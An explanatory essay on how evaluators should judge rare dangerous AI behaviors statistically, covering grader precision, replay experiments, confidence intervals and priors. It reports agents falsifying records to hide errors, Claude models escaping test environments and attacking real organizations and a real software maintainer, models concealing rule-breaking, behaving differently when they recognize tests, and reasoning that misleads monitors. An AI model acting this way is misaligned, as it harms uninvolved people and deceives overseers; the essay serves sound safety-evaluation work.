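# Statistical and practical significance in judging rare dangerous AI behaviors

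## What a few alarming transcripts can show

Before an AI model is released, its developer and sometimes outside evaluators put it in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. The behaviors that worry them most tend to be rare. A model may delete a customer's data without permission, or lie about an error it has made, once in several thousand runs, so even a large test produces only a few cases or none. A result is statistically significant if the data would be improbable (by convention, under 5%) if there were no real difference or effect. It is practically significant if the behavior is common or harmful enough to change what people should do about the model.

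Rare in testing can still mean frequent in use. An evaluation might cover thousands of examples of a model's behavior, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out, while the same model might process billions of queries a day after release. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

In this invented example, an evaluator tests whether an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, will falsify a record to hide its own mistake. The evaluator writes 500 scenarios. In one of them, the agent enters a payment twice and has permission to edit the log that shows it. The agent's behavior varies from run to run, so the evaluator runs each scenario 20 times. This produces 10,000 transcripts, each a full record of one run, including the agent's actions and any visible reasoning. An automated grader, usually another AI model, flags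 14 of them. Human reviewers read the 14 and confirm 4. Three of the 4 come from a single scenario. The previous model had 1 confirmed case on the same tests.

Real evaluations have produced similar results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed and broke into the systems of real organizations. Four of those six runs were of the same scenario.

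### The statistical terms

An effect size is how big a difference is, regardless of how many runs were used to measure it. The evaluator in the example can give it as a ratio (four times as many falsified records) or as a gap (3 more per 10,000 runs). There is good reason to report both, since both are correct but the ratio sounds alarming and the gap sounds negligible.

*The ASA Statement on p-values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. A statistical model is a set of assumptions about how the data arise. In the example, the assumptions are that the two AI models falsify records equally often and that every run is independent of the others. The p-value is then the probability that five cases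 would split between the two AI models at least as unevenly as 4 to 1. This is about 0.38, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the rise is not statistically significant.

The p-value of 0.38 was calculated by assuming that the two models do not differ, so it cannot be read as a 38% chance that the new model is no worse than the old one. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this error and adds that a p-value tests all of its assumptions together. Here, the assumption that the runs are independent looks doubtful. Twenty runs of the same scenario are not twenty independent pieces of evidence, especially when one scenario accounts for three of the four cases. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that on popular benchmarks, allowing for groups of related questions can more than triple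 the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate varies by chance.

A confidence interval gives a range for the quantity of interest. For 4 cases in 10,000 independent runs, a standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 cases per 10,000. If evaluators repeated the whole study many times and the method's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular interval contains it. People misinterpret intervals too, but intervals still seem to mislead them less than significance tests do. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers who see an interval are less likely to declare that an effect does or doesn't exist, and more likely to discuss how large it might be.

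Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true rate rose from 1 to 4 per 10,000 and each model had 10,000 independent runs, a standard exact test like the evaluator's would give a significant result only about one time in ten.

Practical significance has no formula. For falsified records, it depends on what the records are used for, how many chances the model will get to falsify them, and whether anyone would notice.

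### Significant and trivial, or alarming and not significant

Suppose the same evaluator also tracks a formatting fault in which the agent sometimes leaves a stray symbol in a heading. With 100,000 runs per model, the fault rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The difference is 0.2 percentage points and its standard error is about 0.064 points, so the difference is about 3.1 standard errors from zero. This ratio, called z, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. By the usual convention this is strong evidence of a real change, but almost nobody would delay a release over it.

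If the evaluator had used 1,000 runs per model and seen the same two percentages, 20 faults against 22, z would have been about 0.3, far from significant. The number of runs doesn't change how much the fault annoys users. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that with enough repetitions any nonzero difference becomes "significant", and advises authors to lead with the effect size and use the p-value as support.

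The rise in falsified records, from 1 to 4 in 10,000, is the opposite case. It is not statistically significant, but it may matter a great deal, because an agent that makes a bookkeeping error and then edits the log removes the evidence an auditor would need to find it. The test had so little power that its failure to reach significance is very little evidence about whether the new model is worse. Four cases against one are compatible with no change at all, and also with a rise much larger than fourfold. Wasserstein and Lazar state the general principle that a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough, and a large effect can produce an unimpressive one if the sample is small.

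Dangerous actions can become more severe even as they become rarer. In its April 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Reckless actions were less frequent than in earlier models but tended to do more damage. An evaluator who looked only at the rate would have recorded an improvement. For this reason, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that safety measurements should relate how severe a behavior is to how probable it is.

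### Three questions in one transcript

A transcript of an agent falsifying a log raises at least three questions. Can the model do this at all? How often does this happen? Is the model worse than the previous one?

A single confirmed case of a model falsifying records shows that it can, and refutes the hypothesis that it never does. No minimum sample size or p-value is needed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. If nobody told the agent to falsify anything, the transcript shows the capability and a propensity above zero in at least one situation, but not how large that propensity is.

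Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that researchers on AI deception have often used vivid examples in place of that missing number. They compare this to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird", and the episode became famous. But her trainers had not worked out how often she would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and the case for ape language collapsed.

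The comparison seems right about how often something happens, but less apt for whether it can happen at all. One lucky phrase could never have shown that an ape had language, because language is a general ability, whereas a single falsified record is already the harm in question. The evaluator in the example also has a count of all the runs in which nothing happened, which the early ape researchers lacked.

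That count gives a rate only for those 500 scenarios, which the evaluator wrote to tempt the agent. Ordinary users mostly won't try to tempt it. The problem is worse in automated red teaming, where software searches for inputs that make a model fail. Eshra and colleagues observe that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is under any ordinary mix of inputs. OpenAI has tried to get closer to ordinary use by replaying past user conversations with a new model and examining its replies. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) scores this method separately on whether it missed any new kind of misbehavior, whether it correctly predicted the direction of change, and whether its estimated rates matched those seen after release. OpenAI considers the last test the most demanding. In its experiments, the method could not be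 expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 show how much a single transcript can mislead on the second and third questions. They involved three Claude models, and only the newest stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic noted that this fitted a pattern of newer models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reran the newest model from points within its transcript, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

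In the same follow-up, Anthropic rebuilt elements of the incidents as tests to count how often models acted harmfully. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models from the original incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one such test. Two later models did so in roughly 30%. The original transcripts could not have shown these rates. The rates apply to a situation that Anthropic rebuilt because a model had already gone wrong in it, not to cybersecurity tests in general, where the July review had found six bad runs in 141,006.

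### What the evaluator has to decide

The evaluator with 4 confirmed cases, or whoever receives the results, could investigate the transcripts, retest, fix the model, restrict what it may do, delay the release, release it anyway or disclose the finding. These responses don't all need the same evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for stricter standards in research on human-like misbehavior in AI. They accept that an observation of what a model did can be enough on its own to justify monitoring, follow-up or disclosure. Before a developer or regulator restricts deployment, they also want evidence that the behavior reliably causes harm in plausible conditions of use.

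Developers' practice looks broadly similar. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, a day before it had identified all three incidents. During internal testing, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then hid it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic adjusted the training, found no clear case in the final version, and shared the model with a limited set of outside users. It urged them not to deploy the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

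Any of these responses can be a false alarm, which means acting on a problem that isn't there, such as holding back a model that is no worse than its predecessor. It can also be a miss, which means failing to act on a real problem. A miss occurred with Mythos Preview. After an early version passed a 24-hour round of alignment tests, the company began using it internally and discovered the most concerning behaviors only afterwards, by monitoring that use.

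The 5% threshold limits only false alarms, capping their share among comparisons where no difference exists. The share of misses depends on the size of the test. For very rare events, this leads to few false alarms and many misses. If both models falsified records once in 10,000 runs, the exact test would raise a false alarm in fewer than 1 comparison in 1,000, well under the permitted 5%, because so few possible outcomes are uneven enough to count as significant. If the new model falsified records four times as often as the old one, the same test would miss the difference about nine times in ten. The threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do, so it is the same for falsified records as for a stray symbol in a heading, where accepting many misses to avoid false alarms may be sensible.

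One response is to drop the demand for strong evidence whenever a miss would be catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues note that the argument that "more evidence is needed" helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They agree that the right threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do compared with a false alarm. They also think it can be right to act on uncertain evidence, but they object to describing that evidence as settled, because repeated overclaiming draws attention away from real vulnerabilities and makes the people who report them less credible. An evaluator who has found 4 cases in one model and 1 in another can immediately order a few hundred more runs of the scenario that produced three of them, and still write that the comparison between the two models is unresolved.

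## Checking whether the flagged transcripts are real

The evaluator's grader flagged 14 transcripts, and human reviewers rejected 10 of them. A good grader can easily produce this result when the behavior is rare. Suppose that 5 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a falsified record, and that the grader catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean transcripts. It then flags 4 true cases and about 10 of the 9,995 clean transcripts. Only 4 of the 14 flags (29%) are correct, and the fifth true case remains among the thousands of transcripts the grader passed.

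Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the behavior is as well as on the grader. If 50 transcripts contained a falsified record, the same grader would flag 40 of them and the same 10 or so clean ones, for a precision of 80%. With only 5 true cases, a grader that caught all of them would still have a precision of 33%. Halving the rate of wrong flags instead would raise precision to 44%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that missed cases lower the measured rate by the same proportion however rare the behavior is, but the relative error from false flags grows as the true rate falls. An evaluator who reported the raw flags here would put the rate at 14 per 10,000, when the true rate is 5 per 10,000.

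Graders in real use can do much worse than 29%. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, runs 21 automated graders, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting an answer short. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) found that only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags on a set of test cases were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The team then required most graders to fail the same response in several repeated runs before flagging it, chose the grading model separately for each kind of failure, and rewrote the instructions to reserve a fail for clear, serious cases. The revised graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct (49%).

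Stricter grading can miss real cases. The team checked for this with 570 invented severe failures, and the revised graders caught all of them. But the team had designed these failures to be unmistakable, and a real one, such as an agent falsifying a log, may be much less obvious. The smallest set also had only 12 cases, too few to rule out a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

Graders also change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's graders, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become less accurate. The evaluator who confirmed 4 cases for the new model and 1 for the previous model should therefore regrade the old transcripts with the current grader before interpreting the difference.

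### Misses among the unflagged transcripts

Reading the flagged transcripts removes the false flags but doesn't find the cases the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated grader for agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation caught only about a fifth of the defects. If the evaluator's grader had the same catch rate, 4 confirmed cases would imply about 20 true ones.

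Graders may also be more likely to miss the worst cases. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. They missed the incident that Anthropic considered the most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. An agent could get a falsified log entry past a grader in the same way by describing it as routine tidying.

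The direct way to check for missed cases is to have people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but for a rare behavior the sample must be very large. The example has 9,986 unflagged transcripts and one missed case, so a sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including it. If reviewers read 1,000 and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that there are fewer than about 30 missed cases, but that limit is of little use when only 4 cases are confirmed. Even if there were five missed cases, reviewers would have to read about 4,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

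Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated sample sizes that account for missed flaws. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts after finding none, they needed about 75 transcripts if human readers catch 80% of flaws, or about 120 if an automated scanner catches half. Both figures equal 3 divided by the product of the flaw rate and the share of flaws caught. By this formula, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same human readers would take 37,500 transcripts.

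The result of such an audit is easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) audited a grader that looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed details about their owners. Human annotators agreed with 463 of 600 flags (77.2%) and found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts. This 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that the grader got wrong. The paper calls it a false negative rate, which would be the share of true disclosures that the grader missed, and concludes that misses are rare. But if 1.7% of the evaluator's 9,986 unflagged transcripts were missed cases, that would be about 166 misses, and the grader would have caught only 4 of about 170 real cases.

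Evaluators can read fewer transcripts if they first identify something every true case must contain. For example, an agent can't edit a log without using the editing tool, so a script can list every run that used the tool, and reviewers can sample heavily from those runs. If they also sample lightly from the rest, they can estimate the total number of misses by weighting each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

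Anthropic's search for further break-ins used a similar first step. Its July scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring but compatible with a catch rate as low as 40%, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

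The Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), corrects the flagged rate without anyone reading the transcripts. It estimates the true rate as the flagged rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. In the example this is (0.14% − 0.10%) ÷ (80% − 0.10%), or 0.05%, which matches the 5 real cases. But if the false-flag rate were 0.12%, the estimate would be half as large, and at 0.14% it would be zero. Measuring a false-flag rate of 0.1% that precisely would take roughly 100,000 transcripts known to be clean, so it is much easier to read the 14 flagged ones.

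### Reviewing a flagged transcript

Before anyone opens the 14 transcripts, the evaluator should write down what counts as a case. A definition written after reading them will tend to fit whatever the reviewers already suspect. A workable definition might be that the agent, without being told to, changes, adds or deletes a record so that it no longer shows an error the agent made. Under this definition, an agent that reverses the duplicate payment and logs the reversal has done nothing wrong, but one that deletes the second log entry and leaves the second payment in place has falsified the record.

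At least two people should then read each transcript separately, without knowing which model produced it. The evaluator removes the model's name and mixes in transcripts from the previous model, along with some that the grader passed, so that reviewers can't assume every transcript is suspicious. Mohl and colleagues had five reviewers work from written rubrics and settle ambiguous cases as a group. In their final test, the reviewers could also see the scanner's output. This helped them find flaws they would have struggled to find alone, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with the scanner. Reviewers can reduce this risk and still get the help by recording a verdict before they read the grader's explanation, then noting any change of mind.

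Reviewers also grade severity. Mohl and colleagues graded flaws in benchmarks from 0 to 3, and their scale adapts easily to misbehavior. A transcript with no evidence of misbehavior gets 0, and an inconclusive one gets 1. A clear case gets 2 if it doesn't affect the outcome, for instance when the agent corrects a false entry before it finishes, and 3 if it does, for instance when the false entry stays in the accounts. Only transcripts graded 2 or 3 should count as confirmed.

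Looking for innocent causes takes the most work. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for two relevant ones: tools that fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and instructions that omit information the model needs. In the payment scenario, the logging tool might time out and record the wrong entry when the agent tries again. The instructions might include "clean up duplicates", which a reasonable person could take as permission to delete the line. Three of the four confirmed cases come from one scenario, so a single defect in it could invalidate most of the finding. Someone should work through that scenario by hand, using the same tools as the agent.

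An impossible task explains why an agent was under pressure, but doesn't necessarily excuse what it did. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the test software shut down the agent's assigned target after 24 hours, and the agent searched for it on the open internet and broke into unrelated systems. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the agent end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay from the point where it found its target gone, the agent ended the task within four turns. The agent misbehaved in a faulty environment, and a permitted way out would probably have prevented the harm. This suggests the evaluator should check whether the payment scenario gives the agent any legitimate way to report its mistake.

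Reviewers should record what the agent did separately from the reasons it gave. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements. Part of the evidence came from showing fresh copies of the same model the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of its actions during the incident.

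### Replaying the scenario

A replay runs the same scenario many more times to find out whether the behavior recurs. The scenario with three cases in 20 runs might get 200 more. The evaluator should keep the new runs separate from the first 20, which probably overstate the rate because the scenario was singled out for producing three cases. The evaluator then changes one feature at a time, such as the wording of an instruction or the presence of a button for reporting errors, and runs each version equally often. If falsification nearly disappears when the agent has the button, its absence was probably a large part of the cause.

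The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published an unusually detailed replay. In July 2026, it discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) focuses on the most severe run, in which Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. The two organizations did separate analyses but shared findings along the way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked in isolation.

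*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design. During long tasks, the test software periodically summarizes an agent's work, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, edited it with clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers tried from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level, or 225 runs per model. They also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

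Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope when given about four clarifications, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The replay also tested an innocent explanation, that the original summary had misled the model by describing real people as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral terms in every run, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

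The researchers counted a run as continuing the attack even if the model only prepared for it, so the rate of completed attacks could be lower. They also added the clarifications in random combinations, which shows the effect of more evidence but not which piece matters.

Anthropic's September assessment came closer to changing one feature at a time. At one point in the Mythos 5 incident, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. A line stating unambiguously that the target was a live host on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model immediately in 90% of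 replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

Another experiment shows why replays with inserted text need a control. The internal research model that broke off its attack when it recognized a real company did so again in only 5.5% of unaltered replays. Anthropic then inserted different statements at the start of the model's reasoning. The model broke off in every replay when the statement was that the situation was real, in none when it was that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. Inserting even neutral text can therefore change behavior, and an evaluator who compared the "real" version only with unaltered replays would overstate the effect of its content.

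These experiments share two weaknesses. A replay that starts halfway through inherits whatever the agent has already done, so some of the misbehavior may just continue what the agent had started. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results, and has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any absolute rate. This is sensible if the grader makes similar errors on every version, since a steady rate of false flags largely cancels out when two versions are compared. The comparison could mislead if an edit also changed how the model explained itself, and the explanation swayed the grader.

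Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to learn whether the behavior extended beyond one incident, and tested eight models on them. They recorded how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an uninvolved party and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the final step | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
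| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

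The last column affects how to interpret the zeros. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a count of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well behave worse where attacking is easier. An evaluator who finds no falsified records in a scenario should likewise check whether the agent declined to falsify them or couldn't edit the log.

### Models that recognize a test

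A common objection to all such evidence is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which can bias the results in either direction. If the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid if real people could be hurt, so a confirmed case is less representative of its usual behavior. It may also behave better than usual because it realizes somebody is testing its conduct, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

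Both problems appear in the table. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. UK AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the incident replay for this reason, and the model's 32% rate may be higher than it would be on the real internet. The newer Claude models, with rates of 1% or less, were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from better detection of tests.

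Awareness of being tested seems to explain less about Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified alignment in 45% of its answers, so a transcript that never mentions a test doesn't prove that the model was unaware of being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation, mainly because models also say this when it is false. Mythos 5 said it about a real person, and OpenAI has found occasional statements like this in its staff's ordinary use of a model. Anthropic is more cautious about applying results from its newer models to the real world. In its simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment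 was simulated. The two positions are compatible. Bad behavior is weaker evidence about real use when the model has correctly stated that nothing is real, but a model that makes the same statement wrongly can do real damage.

More realistic tests would help. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that replayed user conversations were much harder to tell from real use than traditional tests were. Meanwhile, the evaluator can note whether the agent mentioned a test in each transcript, and can run the scenario with and without the details that reveal it is a test.

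It is a mistake to discard confirmed cases because the agent suspected a test while keeping the clean runs in which it suspected one. Suppose the agent mentions a test in 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, including one of the 4 confirmed cases. Discarding all 2,000 leaves 3 cases in 8,000 runs, almost the same rate as the original 4 in 10,000. Discarding only the confirmed case leaves 3 in 10,000, which lowers the measured rate by a quarter.

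## Estimating a rate from zero or a few events

Four confirmed cases in 10,000 runs is an observed rate of 0.04%. Another 10,000 runs could easily produce 2 cases or 8, so the evaluator needs a range for the true rate. The true rate is the share of runs that would end in a falsified record if the same testing went on forever. Other behaviors the evaluator is testing for may not have appeared, but their true rates could still be above zero.

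### Zero cases

Suppose the evaluator also looked for agents that copy customer data to an outside address, and found none. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, each run has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and all n runs have a chance of (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

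This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have more than 30 patients and report no complications. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% on the complication rate, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

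Zero cases in 10,000 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000. The evaluator would need about 300,000 runs with no cases to lower that upper limit to 1 in 100,000. These limits cover only cases that the grader would catch, so they are too low if the grader misses any.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to treating the 3 in the rule of three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the next 10,000 runs would produce four or more events about 35% of the time.

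*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a clean result only limits the rate to about 1 in 174. A model that failed once in 100 prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so AdvBench is large enough to rule that rate out. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

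### Intervals for a few cases

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, extends this reasoning to 4 cases. Its lower end is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or more cases, and its upper end is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing 4 or fewer. For 4 cases in 10,000 runs, the interval is about 0.011% to 0.102%.

Textbooks usually teach a simpler formula, the normal approximation: p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate in n trials. It assumes observed rates scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. With so few cases, the scatter is lopsided, because a count can't fall below zero but can go well above its average. The formula also estimates the scatter from the observed rate, so a count that is low by chance makes the estimate look more precise as well as lower, and a count of zero gives an interval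 of zero width.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, 37% of evaluations with 10,000 runs would find nothing, and the formula would give each of them an interval containing only zero. Its 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

More runs don't reliably make intervals from the normal approximation more accurate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5% in 94.5% of samples of 591 runs, but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. At 592 runs, the interval for a single case ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true rate in the roughly 15% of samples with exactly one case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. That warning is too narrow for rare behaviors,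 since the approximation is also unreliable with 10,000 runs and 4 cases.

Two common alternatives are the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the test. The table gives 95% intervals in cases per 10,000 runs.

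| Method | 0 cases | 1 case | 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.08 to 7.9 |
| Exact | 0 to 3.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 0.18 to 5.7 | 1.6 to 10.3 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 2.5 | 0.11 to 4.7 | 1.4 to 9.5 |

The exact upper limit for zero cases is 3.7 here, rather than the 3.0 given by the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

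Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level. They prefer the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. But both groups judged the methods over the full range of possible rates, and both Wilson and Jeffreys can be unreliable close to zero. With 10,000 runs and a true rate just under 0.18 per 10,000, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single case puts the whole interval above it. The Jeffreys interval's error is more dangerous because it can understate the risk. After zero cases in 10,000 runs, it excludes a true rate of 2.6 per 10,000, although a model with that rate would produce zero cases about 7% of the time. Brown and colleagues offer a modified Jeffreys interval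 that uses the exact limit when the count is zero.

The exact interval seems the better default for dangerous behavior because its guarantee holds at every true rate, as long as the runs are independent. Its upper limit is only slightly higher, at 10.2 instead of 9.5 for 4 cases.

### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis can use what the evaluator knows before testing, for instance that the previous model had 1 case in 10,000 runs. The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which works roughly like having already seen *a* cases in *a* + *b* runs. After *r* cases in *n* new runs, the average of the updated distribution is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

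The choice of a and b can matter more than the data when there are only zero or one cases, though it would hardly matter with hundreds. The next table gives, per 10,000 runs, the updated average and the limit below which 95% of the probability lies.

| Prior | 0 cases: average | 0 cases: limit | 1 case: average | 1 case: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
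| Jeffreys (a = ½, b = ½) | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 case in 10,000 earlier runs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 cases in 1,000 earlier runs | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Statisticians use both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior to represent having little information, yet after a clean result the uniform prior gives an average twice as high. The prior in the last row gives a much lower limit after zero cases than the one above it, even though it has the same average and a tenth of the weight, and so appears to assume less. This happens because most of its probability lies very close to zero and stays there after a clean result. With one case instead of zero, its average would be eleven times as high.

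Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. An older X-ray contrast agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but with a prior centered on the old agent's risk, the 95% limit was 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues think it is more candid to use the second analysis, because nobody seriously believed that the new agent might harm half of its patients, as the uniform prior allows.

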